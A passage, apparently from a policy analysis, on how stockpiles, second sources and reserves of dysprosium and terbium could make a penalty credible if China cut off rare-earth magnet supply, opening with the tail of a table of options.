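| Second source for half the supply | 4 | 75 percent |
| Both | 1 | 100 percent |

A stockpile has to be refilled once it is used, and China could wait until it ran out. A second source keeps working but takes years to build. Beijing also has to know that these reserves exist, since a secret stockpile would reduce the harm from retaliation without making the threat of punishment more believable beforehand.

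A second source of ordinary magnets would not help a factory that had run out of dysprosium, so the result in the last row also depends on a supply of heavy rare earths. Manufacturers use so little of these that a reserve should be affordable, though large purchases would push up prices and Beijing could refuse to license the exports. Spending on a reserve of dysprosium and terbium for the factories that could not run without them would probably add more to the credibility of a tampering penalty than spending the same sum on ordinary magnets.
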